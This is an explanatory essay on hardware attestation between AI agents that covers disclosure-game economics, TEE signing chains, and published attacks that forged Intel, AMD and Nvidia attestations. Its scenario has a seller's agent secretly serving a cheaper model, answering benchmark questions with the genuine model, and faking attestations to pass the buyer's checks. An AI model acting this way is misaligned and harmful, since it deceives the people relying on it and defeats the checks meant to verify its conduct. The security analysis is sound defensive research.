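# Forgeable hardware attestation and disclosure games with costly lying

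## Background: evidence, silence and lies between two agents

In hardware attestation, a computer chip signs a statement about the program it runs, so that someone without access to the machine can check what it is doing. This could help AI agents (programs built on language models that plan and act on behalf of a person or a company) buy services from one another. The buying agent can't see the selling agent's code or the machine it runs on, and sellers have reasons to exaggerate. A signature from the chip would save the buyer from having to take the seller's word, provided it was hard to forge. Since 2018, however, security researchers have repeatedly forged such statements, in some cases cheaply. Evidence is worth less when a liar can also produce it. How much less depends on incentives as much as on chips, and economists have had tools for studying this since the early 1980s.

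### The seller's agent and the buyer's agent

Suppose a seller's agent offers to run a computation on an AI model for a buyer's agent. The computation's quality t ranges from 0, where the output is no better than what the buyer could get for free, to 1, where it comes from the best model on the market. Only the seller's agent knows t. It can choose to show an attestation before the buyer's agent names a price. A computation of quality t is worth 100t dollars to a buyer, and several buyers' agents compete for it, so the price rises to what they expect the computation to be worth.

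The prover is the agent that shows the evidence, and the receiver is the agent that judges it and acts. Economists mostly call the prover the "sender". The prover's type, here t, is what the prover knows and the receiver does not, so "the lowest type" is a seller whose computation has the lowest quality. Two agents can also take both roles in turn. In *InterSAGE*'s (2026) protocol, each agent attests to the other through a challenge and a response before they deal. In *NDAI Agreements* (2025), a seller's agent and a buyer's agent bargain inside the same protected hardware.

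The temptation in the example is real. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) considers companies that sell access to one language model but could secretly serve a cheaper one, such as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters instead of 405 billion, or a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and computing time. Buyers who see only the output have trouble detecting the substitution. Classifiers trained to distinguish the text of four models from that of their quantized copies did about as well as chance. A statistical comparison of outputs did better on larger models, but fell to chance level when the provider used the substitute for only a fifth of queries. A provider that recognizes a benchmark question can also use the genuine model to answer it. *IMMACULATE* (2026) likewise assumes a rational provider that breaks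 its promises to cut its costs or raise its bill.

### What an attestation asserts

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a processor meant to keep code and data private and unaltered, even from the machine's owner. An attestation is a statement, signed by the chip, that the chip is genuine, is in a particular state and is running a particular program. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) includes the firmware version and patch level in that state, and describes a remote party that checks all of this before sending any sensitive data. The signature is trusted because a chain of keys links it to the chip's maker. As Cai and colleagues point out, a buyer who relies on it therefore trusts the manufacturer's hardware instead of the provider's honesty. They found little slowdown, with throughput falling by under 3 percent on an NVIDIA H100 chip serving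 64 simultaneous requests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

An attestation identifies a program. The chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the code it has loaded, and this hash (the measurement) goes into the signed statement. The receiver can judge quality only from what it already knows about the program behind the measurement. In the example, the buyer's agent would need to know that the measurement belongs to particular server software, that this software loads only model weights with a certain hash, and that those weights are the model worth $100. Cai and colleagues therefore say that buyers need open-source server software and some way to obtain and check the hashes.

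Without that knowledge, even a genuine attestation can be of little use. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), a developer wraps a private agent in a public safety filter, and the chip attests to the wrapper. A user can compare the measurement with that of the open-source code to learn that the filter ran, but cannot tell from the attestation how good the agent inside the wrapper is. Suppose from here on that buyers have the knowledge they need, so that an attestation amounts to the claim "my quality is t".

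### Hard evidence and unraveling

Economists call evidence hard when only someone whose claim is true can present it. If attestations were hard evidence, only a seller with t = 1 could attest to t = 1. A seller could still say nothing, but Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed why weak sellers can't pass for average by doing so.

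Suppose there are three equally likely types of seller, t = 0, t = 0.5 and t = 1, worth $0, $50 and $100. If nobody attests, buyers pay the average, $50. The best seller then gains by attesting, because it gets $100 instead of $50, while the middle seller gets $50 either way. But once the best sellers attest, buyers know that a silent seller is the middle or lowest type, and the price after silence drops to $25. Now the middle seller gains by attesting, because it gets $50 instead of $25. Only the lowest type is left silent, so the price after silence drops to $0. The lowest seller gets $0 whether or not it attests to t = 0. Buyers therefore end up knowing every seller's quality, even if the lowest type stays silent. Economists call this argument unraveling.

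Vague claims unravel in the same way as silence. In Grossman's example, a box may hold up to 100 apples. A seller who labels it "at least six" has exactly six, because with seven he would have written seven and charged more. In his general proof, p(i) is the price of quality i when buyers know it for certain. A seller of quality i can always prove it exactly and collect p(i), so no seller accepts less. If sellers of two different qualities made the same disclosure, buyers would pay something between the two values, and the better seller would get less than he could by proving his quality. So sellers of different qualities never make the same disclosure.

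In Milgrom's version, a salesman has several pieces of data about his product and can report or conceal each one, but cannot misreport it. The buyer does best to adopt what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assume the worst about anything the salesman withholds. The salesman's best strategy against such a buyer is to disclose everything.

Both results describe an equilibrium, in which the prover does as well as it can given how the receiver responds, the receiver does as well as it can given its beliefs, and those beliefs fit what provers of each type do. Types separate in an equilibrium when the receiver can tell them apart by their messages, and they pool when they send the same message. Unraveling is the claim that with hard evidence every equilibrium separates all types. To prove this, Milgrom had to exclude one case, in which the buyer resolves to ignore all reports and the salesman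 therefore never makes an informative one. He did so by requiring the buyer to act on any report he receives.

### Where the unraveling stops

The argument requires evidence that is free to show. Grossman restricted it to facts that a seller can state and a buyer can check at negligible cost. If an attestation cost the seller $30 to produce, the best seller would still attest and net $70. In the next round, however, the middle seller would net $20 by attesting and $25 by staying silent, so it would stay silent. The argument can stop there, with the two lower types pooled.

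Buyers must also know that the prover has the evidence. Grossman's customers know that the seller has counted his apples, and Milgrom explicitly assumes that his buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know." Suppose that half the sellers of each quality own no chip with a TEE, and that buyers cannot tell which half. Some sellers are then silent because they cannot attest. If the best and middle sellers attest whenever they can, a silent seller is worth $37.50 on average, and a seller of the lowest type who owns such a chip can collect that amount by leaving it unused. For AI agents, this condition is probably the one most often violated today, because many honest providers run on ordinary hardware.

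Disclosure also depends on how the receiver can respond. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, note that a receiver who can only buy or not buy gives the best sellers little reason to distinguish themselves, because they lose nothing by pooling with somewhat worse sellers as long as the buyer still buys. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, study receivers who respond to disclosure with a take-it-or-leave-it offer, such as a monopolist who learns what a customer would pay and charges exactly that. Someone who faces such an offer never gains by revealing everything, and the equilibria range from full disclosure to none. The example therefore has several competing buyers, since a lone buyer's agent could offer the seller only its cost whatever the attestation showed, and the best seller would have no reason to produce one. Ali and colleagues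 also list naive receivers, who fail to assume the worst when a sender stays silent, among the known obstacles to full disclosure.

The last condition is that nobody can fake the evidence. Grossman and Milgrom had ordinary institutions in mind: laws against false advertising, product demonstrations, and warranties on facts that an outsider can check after the sale. An attestation relies instead on a secret key inside a chip. If a seller of the lowest type can get around that key and attest to t = 1, the argument fails in its first round, because the best seller can no longer show anything that the worst seller can't.

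### Cheap talk

At the opposite extreme, an agent can make any claim, true or false, at no cost. Economists call this cheap talk, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the founding model. In the example of the three sellers, each would now just announce its quality. If buyers paid $100 to everyone who said "t = 1", all three types would say it, and buyers would pay $100 for computations worth $50 on average. So buyers pay $50 whatever they hear, and all types pool.

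*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) makes the same point with a job applicant, Sally, who wants the demanding and better-paid job whether or not she can do it. Her claim to high ability conveys nothing, since she would make it even if her ability were low. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores all talk.

Cheap talk can carry information when the speaker wants to exaggerate only a little. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally has ability t and wants the employer to believe it is higher by a fixed amount b, because a job far beyond her would make her miserable. Suppose that ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that b is 0.1, and that Sally prefers whichever estimate is closer to the one she wants. She can then credibly say whether her ability is below or above 0.3, and the employer will estimate it at 0.15 in the first case and 0.65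 in the second. If her ability is exactly 0.3, she wants an estimate of 0.4, which is midway between the two. She therefore prefers the lower estimate if her ability is below 0.3 and the higher one if it is above, so she has no reason to lie, though her message is coarse.

Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of their model, the sender in effect reports only which interval the type lies in. They also showed that, in a certain sense, the sender conveys more information when the two parties' interests are closer. In Sally's case the dividing line is at 0.5 − 2b, so it falls as her wish to exaggerate grows. At b = 0.25 it reaches zero and her message conveys nothing. The seller of the computation is a more extreme case, because it wants the highest price it can get at every t, so no dividing line can hold.

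### Between the poles

Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, connects the disclosure game to cheap talk. Messages have accepted meanings, and a message is a lie when its accepted meaning is false, whether or not it deceives anyone. A sender who lies incurs a penalty K. The game is cheap talk when K is zero, and messages are as reliable as hard evidence when K is large enough that no sender would ever lie. In the example, if buyers took attestations at face value, the lowest seller would gain $100 from a false one, so any K above $100 would keep all three types honest.

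A forged attestation is a lie in this sense because its accepted meaning, that a particular program is running on a genuine chip in a particular state, is false. What the forger spends on it corresponds to K. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, describes verifiable disclosure and cheap talk as "two extremes in a continuum of possibilities", and models the cases between them, with bigger lies costing more. If a seller can fake an attestation at a price, its place on that continuum depends on what the forger has to break, and therefore on whose keys the signature relies on.

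## How an attestation is signed and whose keys it rests on

A receiver verifies an attestation by checking its signature, then the certificate for the key that made the signature, then the certificate for the key that signed that certificate, and so on until it reaches a key it already trusts, which belongs to the company that made the chip. A forger can attack this chain at any link, and how much they could do with a stolen key depends on which key it is.

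### One attestation from challenge to verdict

Suppose the seller's agent runs on an AMD server, in a virtual machine under SEV-SNP, AMD's current TEE. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains the design step by step. SEV-SNP treats the hypervisor, the software the server's owner uses to run virtual machines, as an attacker, and encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds.

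The buyer's agent first sends a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before, and the signed report must contain it. Otherwise the seller could save a genuine report from a day when it ran the $100 model and reuse it after switching to a cheaper one.

The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate core on the same piece of silicon with its own firmware, computes the measurement when the virtual machine starts. For each page of memory it loads, it hashes together the running result, a hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and permissions. Changing one byte changes the final value, and so does loading the same pages in a different order. To know which value to expect, somebody has to rebuild the software byte for byte, and a timestamp left in the file by a compiler is enough to prevent a match.

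The measurement covers only what the machine loads at launch: its boot firmware, the operating system's kernel and a few related items. It doesn't cover files on disk or later downloads. An AI model's weights would normally arrive that way, so the measured software has to check their hash.

The virtual machine now requests a report from the secure processor and supplies 64 bytes to include in it. These bytes contain a hash of the nonce and the public key that the machine uses for its encrypted connection to the buyer. If they contained only the nonce, the seller could pass it to an honest machine elsewhere, collect a genuine report and serve the buyer from a worse machine. Including the connection key lets the buyer's agent verify that its connection ends inside the machine that the report describes. The secure processor adds the measurement, the firmware versions and the chip's identifier,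 then signs the result, which is about a kilobyte, with its attestation key.

The buyer's agent fetches the certificate for that key and the two above it from AMD, and checks each signature up to AMD's root key. It has to compare this root key with a copy it already holds, since an attacker on the network could otherwise supply a fake root key and certificate chain. It also checks AMD's list of revoked certificates. A valid signature shows only that a genuine chip made the report, so the agent still has to check the report's measurement and nonce, whether debugging is off, and whether the firmware is recent enough.

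Old firmware may have known security flaws. With AMD chips, the receiver sets the minimum version it will accept. Intel supplies a file on the status of each firmware version, which expires 30 days after download according to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for companies that run such servers. A buyer's agent that refreshes the file only when it expires may therefore accept a firmware version for weeks after Intel has marked it out of date.

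Even a report that passes every check doesn't show that the program is free of bugs, or that nobody has broken into it since it started.

### Intel's chain

Intel has two TEEs. SGX protects part of a program, called an enclave, and the newer TDX protects an entire virtual machine. Attestations from both depend on the same keys.

An attestation ultimately rests on secrets that the factory permanently sets in the chip's fuses. *TeeMAF* (Liu, Lee and Qiao, 2026) describes two of them: a root provisioning key, which the processor uses to identify itself as genuine, and a root sealing key, which enclaves use to encrypt data they store. The processor derives a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) from the root provisioning key. Intel says that only enclaves it has signed can access the PCK. The Provisioning Certification Enclave is the one that uses it.

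A separate enclave, the quoting enclave, signs attestations with an attestation key it creates, rather than with the PCK. It sends the public half of this key to Intel's Provisioning Certification Enclave, which vouches for it by signing it with the PCK. When a virtual machine under TDX requests an attestation, the hardware produces a report. The quoting enclave checks that the report comes from the same machine, then signs it to produce a quote. The buyer's agent checks the quote by following the chain from the attestation key to the PCK, and from the PCK's certificate to Intel's root certificate.

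When a server with Xeon Scalable processors first boots, the processors generate random platform keys, which they share, and derive the PCK from those instead of from a factory secret. Intel's attestation service has no record of the new keys, so the owner has to register the machine. Each processor signs a manifest with a key it derives from its own fuses, and Intel checks the signatures against a database of every processor it has certified. The manifest also contains the platform keys, encrypted so that only the registration service can read them.

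### AMD's chain and the versioned key

AMD's chain is shorter. The AMD root key signs an intermediate key, the intermediate key signs a certificate for the chip's attestation key, and the secure processor signs reports directly with that key. Under AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), the root and intermediate certificates last 25 years and a chip's certificate lasts seven.

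The chip's key, the VCEK, is called "versioned" because it changes with the firmware. In AMD's earlier TEEs, a chip had one fixed key, and the firmware version was only a field in the report. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that an attacker could install old firmware with a known vulnerability, exploit it to steal the key, and then sign reports that falsely listed the newest firmware version. Updating the firmware could not repair the damage because it did not change the key.

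The VCEK comes from a chain of hashes. Firmware versions run from 0 to 255, and a secret root seed in the chip serves as s(255). Each lower secret is the hash of the one above it:

s(i − 1) = H(s(i))

The secret for version v, written s(v), is therefore the root seed hashed 255 − v times. Version 3 takes 252 hashes and version 4 takes 251, so anyone who holds s(4) can get s(3) by hashing once more. Getting s(4) from s(3) would require recovering a hash's input from its output, which good hash functions make infeasible.

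Code in the chip's read-only memory does this hashing. Before handing control to the bootloader, the first piece of firmware that AMD can replace, this code locks the root seed and erases the secrets for newer versions. Each further piece of firmware gets its own chain. To start one, the chip puts zeros in front of the current secret and hashes the result, which yields a value that lies on no earlier chain. The final key therefore depends on the version of every piece of firmware.

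AMD wanted newer firmware to be able to sign with an older version's key. After an update, for example, a machine can keep using the old key until the new certificate arrives. The one-way chain limits which reports a thief can forge. Someone who breaks into version 5 of a chip's firmware and copies its secret can forge reports for versions 0 to 5, but a buyer's agent that insists on version 6 rejects them all. This limit holds only while the root seed stays inside the chip, and Shen and Qin extracted the seed from AMD's first SEV-SNP processors.

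### Why a GPU's attestation needs the processor's

Large AI models do most of their computing on GPUs, which a CPU's TEE does not cover, so Nvidia's H100 and its successors have their own TEE mode. Each GPU has a private key in its fuses and a certificate chain that ends at an Nvidia root key. The GPU signs a report that contains a nonce and measurements of its firmware and settings, and the receiver compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes.

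The buyer's evidence about the seller's program and the model's weights has to come from the processor's attestation. The GPU's report doesn't identify the program, which runs on the processor, and the weights reach the GPU as data. The GPU's driver links the two chips. It runs inside the protected virtual machine, checks the GPU's report and sets up an encrypted channel between the processor and the GPU.

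A buyer's agent thus depends on both the processor's manufacturer and the GPU's, but more on the processor's. If a seller can fake the processor's attestation, the seller could have replaced the software that was supposed to check the GPU. A genuine GPU report then shows only that a genuine GPU somewhere signed a response to the nonce.

### Group signatures and per-device keys

Intel's original attestation scheme for SGX, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), hid which chip had signed. Many processors form a group with a single public key, and each processor has its own private key. According to Intel, a valid signature establishes that a member of a valid group made it. Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018) gives privacy as the reason for this choice.

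Data centers had less use for EPID's anonymity and objected to having to check its signatures through Intel's online service. Intel acknowledges that some customers did not want to outsource trust decisions, that peer-to-peer networks work better without a single point of verification, and that EPID's privacy conflicts with requirements in some settings. Intel's alternative gives each machine its own certificate and uses ordinary signatures, which anyone can check.

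Separate certificates also make it easier to deal with theft. Intel publishes a list of revoked PCK certificates, so it can cut off one machine without affecting the rest. EPID also allowed revocation. Intel could ban a private key that had become public, or ban whoever had made a particular signature. But a thief who kept a stolen key secret could sign for a hundred sellers, and the signatures would look unrelated. With per-device keys, buyers who compared attestations would see that all hundred sellers' signatures traced to one machine.

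AMD's certificates also identify the chip, but revoking a single chip's certificate looks awkward because a standard revocation list identifies certificates by serial number, and AMD gives every chip's certificate the serial number zero. AMD could refuse to issue new certificates for a compromised chip, but any the forger had already downloaded would stay valid for up to seven years. Receivers would probably do better to keep their own list of chips they reject.

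Cloud companies can also choose not to reveal which chip signed an attestation. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes a key, specific to a cloud provider and a firmware version, that the provider loads onto its machines. Asad and colleagues regard it as equivalent to the VCEK for showing that the hardware is genuine. The two differ after a theft, because a thief with a provider's VLEK could pose as any of its machines of that generation, and revoking the key would cut off all of them.

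### The manufacturer as a possible forger

A receiver trusts a chip's key because the manufacturer has certified it, but the manufacturer could certify any key. AMD could create a key pair on an ordinary laptop, certify it as a chip's, and use it to sign a report about any program and firmware it liked, and the report would pass every check. Intel and Nvidia could do the same. Asad and colleagues say that SEV-SNP replaces trust in many parties with "concentrated trust in one".

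An invented chip might leave a trace, because its certificate would be for hardware that nobody bought. But a manufacturer that kept the secrets of real chips could impersonate an existing one exactly, so it matters which secrets manufacturers keep.

Attestation depends on the root provisioning key. Liu and colleagues report that an offline facility at Intel generates this key and keeps a copy. Intel states that it removes all traces of a different key, the root seal key, after burning it into the processor, but an impostor doesn't need that one. Anyone who has the provisioning certification key (PCK) can certify a new attestation key that receivers will accept.

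When a server registers, it sends Intel its platform keys. Intel stores the keys if the owner registers directly. If the owner registers indirectly, Intel doesn't store them, and the owner must send them again with every certificate request. In both cases, the registration service computes the public half of the PCK from the platform keys. The private half is derived from the same keys, so the service could presumably compute it too, although Intel mentions only the public half.

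AMD probably keeps each chip's seed, or something equivalent, and could compute every private key that the chip will ever use. The evidence for this is indirect. AMD's key server makes each chip certificate on request instead of storing it, and it does so for any permitted combination of firmware versions, including versions that AMD has not released yet. On Milan, the first SEV-SNP generation, the permitted ranges allow 128 × 128 × 128 × 256 combinations, or about 537 million for each chip. AMD is unlikely to have computed that many public keys per chip in advance. For the cloud providers' keys, Asad and colleagues state explicitly that AMD maintains the seeds.

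A manufacturer has little reason to help a seller cheat a buyer out of $100, because discovery would endanger a far larger business. This changes if the manufacturer is also the seller. Google and Amazon, for example, both design AI chips and sell computation on them. If such a company vouched for its own computation with its own root key, a false attestation would cost it nothing to make. Apart from the risk to the company's reputation, its attestation would be cheap talk.

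A government might also force a manufacturer to sign a false chip certificate. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write and sign special software so that the FBI could guess the passcode of a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected, and the government dropped the case after it found another way in, so no appeals court ruled on the order. A judge in New York refused a related request the same month. Signing a false certificate would take far less engineering than the software the FBI wanted from Apple, and if the order were secret, buyers would have no way to notice. This risk hardly matters when two companies' agents are bargaining over a computation, but it could matter a great deal if two governments used attestations to check each other's AI systems, since Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American.

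Signing keys can also leak. In 2022 hackers published two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, and others soon used them to pass off malware as Nvidia software. In 2023 intruders at the computer maker MSI leaked its private keys for signing firmware, including keys for Intel's Boot Guard, which checks the first code a computer runs. Computers already sold had the matching values in their fuses, so MSI could not simply switch to new keys. Neither leak exposed a root key for attestation. AMD keeps its root key in hardware security modules, devices that sign with a key without releasing it, and Asad and colleagues say AMD uses it only to sign the intermediate keys.

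### What a proof of unforgeability covers

A forger could also try to produce a valid signature without any secret key. In *Formally-verified Security against Forgery of Remote Attestation using SSProve*, Zain, Mähn and colleagues (2025) set out to rule this out with about 2,400 lines written for Rocq, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows.

A signature scheme has three procedures. KeyGen makes a secret key and a public key, Sign uses the secret key to sign a message, and VerSig uses the public key to check the signature. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if an attacker who can request signatures on any messages of its choice has only a negligible chance of producing a valid message-signature pair that the signer never issued.

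Zain and colleagues recast this as a comparison between two systems. The real system checks signatures with VerSig. The ideal system keeps a list of every signature it has issued and accepts nothing else, so nobody can forge anything. The attacker's advantage, Adv, measures how well it can tell which of the two it faces. An attestation in this model is a signature on a hash of the machine's state and the receiver's challenge. The central result is an inequality:

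Adv(attestation) ≤ Adv(signature)

They also prove that the right-hand side is zero for the signature protocol they define, and conclude that attestation is secure against forgery.

The zero should arouse suspicion, because no ordinary signature scheme is safe against an attacker with unlimited computing power, who could try every possible key. It appears because the protocol in the proof signs a message and then checks that same signature. The argument therefore rests on the assumption that VerSig accepts genuine signatures, which Zain and colleagues verified for a scheme based on RSA. They could not prove the harder version, in which the attacker may submit a signature from anywhere. They attribute this to a mismatch between cryptography textbooks and their software framework, and leave open which of them should change. The unproven case is the one that matters to a buyer's agent, because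 forging means submitting a signature that Sign never produced.

The inequality still holds in the harder version, and it is the more useful result. It means forging an attestation is at least as hard as forging a signature. Confidence in the signatures has to come from elsewhere, mainly decades of failed attempts to break the standard schemes.

Even the inequality holds only under certain conditions. In the harder version, it requires that no two inputs share a hash. No real hash function strictly satisfies this, although finding two inputs that share a hash is infeasible for a good one. The machine's state is assumed to be constant, which suits a single check after startup. The attacker is also assumed to be able to call the procedures but never see the secret key. Someone who copies the attestation key out of a chip can run Sign as the chip does, and VerSig will accept the result. If an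 attacker makes a genuine chip report a false measurement, VerSig will accept that signature too.

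## How attestations have been forged, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly stolen the keys that sign attestations and made genuine chips sign false measurements. They have also found software that accepts a genuine attestation from the wrong machine. The technique matters less to a buyer's agent than what the attacker gets from it. An attacker who has copied a key can forge attestations without the machine it came from, but one who makes a chip sign false measurements needs that chip running for every forgery. Firmware updates from the manufacturer stop some of these attacks but not others.

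### Keys copied out of Intel's enclaves

Intel's attestation keys belong to enclaves. Enclaves run on the main processor alongside the machine owner's software and keep their data encrypted in ordinary memory. Attackers have targeted both the processor and the memory.

Foreshadow, which researchers published in August 2018, targeted the processor. To save time, a processor executes some instructions before determining whether they should run. It discards the results if they should not have run, but they leave traces in its caches (small stores of recently used data) that other software can detect. The researchers used these traces to recover the attestation key of Intel's quoting enclave. Intel responded with microcode updates, which change how a processor carries out its instructions.

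In *SGAxe* (2020), van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues repeated the theft on a computer with all of Intel's fixes installed. The quoting enclave stores its attestation key encrypted on disk. They read the encryption key out of the enclave and used it to decrypt the attestation key. Their method worked even while an enclave was idle, so more careful programming inside the enclave could not have stopped it. Anyone with the attestation key could build what they call a malicious simulator, an ordinary, unprotected program that passes Intel's entire attestation process.

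The key could also have done damage far beyond one machine. Intel still used its group signature scheme then, and each group contained millions of processors. In the scheme's anonymous mode, a forged signature could not be traced to a particular processor in the group, although van Schaik and colleagues note that Intel did not recommend this mode by default. Intel told them it would release a microcode fix in June 2020, eight months after they reported the problem.

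Such a fix can prevent new thefts and also protect buyers from keys already stolen, because attestation keys change with every update to a chip's trusted firmware, as Sakurai notes in *TEE Anchor* (2026). A buyer's agent that accepts only the newest firmware will reject anything signed with a stolen older key.

The attacks of 2025 targeted memory, and no update can fix them. Intel's and AMD's server chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker can watch the traffic with an interposer, a small board that sits between a memory module and its socket. The attacker can't read the encrypted traffic, but can spot repeated ciphertexts and gradually learn what data they stand for. If an enclave is signing something at the time, the repetitions can reveal its key.

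WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, did this to the SGX quoting enclave on third-generation Xeon processors, which use DDR4, an older type of memory. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying the machine was in "fully trusted status", so a receiver checking for old firmware would have found nothing wrong.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended the attack to the newer DDR5 memory and to TDX. They also copied a key one level higher, the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which Intel's own enclave uses to certify attestation keys. With it, they could certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one of their forged TDX quotes contained nonsensical measurements and still received UpToDate, Intel's best status.

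A forged TDX quote also undermines the attestation of AI hardware. Chuang and colleagues took an Nvidia GPU's attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own. They got two applications, including a front end for a language model, through Nvidia's checks while running them without TEE protection. A seller could serve a cheaper model the same way.

TEE.fail achieved less on AMD's chips. Chuang and colleagues read a signing key that a program was using inside a protected virtual machine, but they did not get AMD's attestation key. The attack worked even with ciphertext hiding, a feature that keeps the hypervisor from seeing encrypted memory, switched on. Sakurai explains that an attacker who can read memory can extract the attestation key only if it is held in main memory, as it is with SGX and TDX. AMD's key stays in the secure processor.

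Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected platforms and says the attack falls outside what Intel promises to protect against. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that microcode cannot change how existing chips encrypt memory. An update would still give a machine a new PCK, but its owner could copy that one too. Intel's earlier SGX chips for desktop computers encrypted the same data differently each time. Intel dropped this on servers to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

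### Faults and misdirected memory

Plundervolt, from 2019, used software to lower a processor's voltage until an enclave made calculation errors that revealed secrets. According to *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021), Plundervolt and two similar attacks could extract keys from cryptographic operations inside enclaves. A program in the enclave was using those keys for its own purposes. The researchers did not report taking an attestation key, so Plundervolt doesn't quite belong in the lists of attestation attacks where it often appears. Intel responded by blocking software control of the voltage.

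BadRAM, a 2024 attack, makes a memory module report more capacity than it has, so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory. The processor guards only one of them, so the attacker uses the other. According to Wilke, who took part in the research, this let attackers write to protected memory on AMD's SEV-SNP and forge attestation reports. The chip itself signed the false reports, and the attacker never learned a key. SGX and TDX already had defenses against this. AMD treated BadRAM as a vulnerability, gave it a severity score of 5.3 out of 10, and released firmware that checks for false addresses at startup.

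Battering RAM (2025) evades that check because its interposer creates the second address only after the computer has started. On Intel's third-generation Xeon chips, this let the attacker read and change SGX memory at will. Intel (2025) accepts that the method can reach SGX attestation keys, so one attack on those chips can yield a key for use elsewhere. SecurityWeek reported that both manufacturers said attacks requiring physical access were out of scope, and that the researchers confirmed neither software nor firmware could fix the flaw. Intel pointed customers with newer Xeons to an optional mode that cryptographically checks the integrity of memory.

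### A true signature on a false measurement

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues forged attestations from Intel TDX without learning any key (*DDRop*, 2026). Memory encryption on TDX servers hides data but doesn't show whether the data is current. Their interposer makes the memory discard selected writes, so the processor uses the old data without detecting that it is out of date.

They used this to give their own virtual machine access to memory it should never reach. That memory included the launch measurement that TDX's trusted firmware had recorded for the virtual machine, and they replaced it with that of a legitimate program. When the virtual machine requested an attestation, the firmware reported the false measurement.

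If the seller's agent did this, it would start a virtual machine with a cheap model, give the machine the measurement of the server software that loads the $100 model, and request a quote containing the buyer's nonce and its own connection key. Only the measurement in the quote would be false. The signature would be genuine, the nonce fresh and the firmware up to date, and the buyer's agent would be connected to the machine that the quote describes.

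The optional integrity mode that Intel recommended after Battering RAM doesn't prevent this, because it separates virtual machines that have different encryption keys, and here the attacker alters a record encrypted under its own machine's key. Security engineers usually think of the virtual machine as the victim, but a dishonest prover attacks its own. The mode does stop another use of DDRop, in which the attacker switches someone else's virtual machine into debug mode and reads its memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed the attack in September 2026 in coordination with Intel and AMD. DDRop can also interfere with virtual machines on AMD's chips, but the team demonstrated the forged measurement on TDX.

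On AMD's SEV-SNP, three attacks in 2026 forged attestations using only software. All three exploit the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor. When SEV-SNP starts, the secure processor fills in a table in memory that records who owns each page. Later checks rely on that table, and the secure processor relies on the network to deliver its writes. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* traces the problem to AMD's original design of the network, which was meant for computers with trustworthy startup firmware (the BIOS) and hypervisors, and let both change its routing. SEV-SNP treats both as hostile but still lets them change some of the routing.

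Fabricked, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, diverts the writes that should fill the table. This lets the hypervisor change protected memory, including the measurement that goes into attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reported that the attack succeeds every time. AMD issued a fix.

*BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) redirected the secure processor's writes to the processor's own settings. The hypervisor isn't allowed to change those settings, but the secure processor is, so an attacker can use it to switch off protections. Security researchers call a privileged component misused in this way a confused deputy. The attack forged attestations in every attempt on Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors, the two most recent AMD server generations tested. AMD agreed that the attack was in scope and published an advisory in May 2026 with two CVE numbers, which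 identify entries in the public catalog of security flaws.

Mior followed in November. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that an ETH Zurich team, including some of the researchers behind Fabricked, again diverted the secure processor's writes during startup, but through a different flaw. The team then copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's attestation reports from then on described the harmless software. The attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS. The team tested one Zen 5 chip and considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected. AMD dated its first firmware fix August 12, before the disclosure, and planned to give server makers the rest in December.

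Firmware fixes work well against these three attacks, as long as AMD raises the version number with each fix. The secure processor still reports its true firmware version, so a receiver can reject machines that lack the update. But fixes take time. Giersfeld and colleagues told AMD about BreakFAST in September 2025 and kept it secret until May 2026, and even after a fix exists, server makers have to pass it on.

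A measurement can also be accurate and still mislead. Shen and Qin mention BadAML, an attack that doesn't change the measurement. The host gives a virtual machine tables that describe the hardware, and the launch measurement doesn't include them. These tables may contain small programs, which a malicious host can use to insert code into the operating system. A seller could therefore start the software identified in its attestation and then change how it behaves.

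### The secret from which a chip's keys come

An attacker who copies an AMD attestation key can use it only until the next firmware update, but a stolen root seed stays useful for the life of the chip, because every past and future key is derived from it.

Buhren and Krachenfels extracted the root seed in 2021 from server processors in their laboratory. The secure processor checks that AMD has signed its firmware, and a well-timed dip in the supply voltage made it accept their own signing key instead. They could then load their own firmware and set its version number, which they made 255, the highest. In AMD's chain of hashes, the secret for that version is the root seed itself, so the chip provided the root seed to their firmware, as designed.

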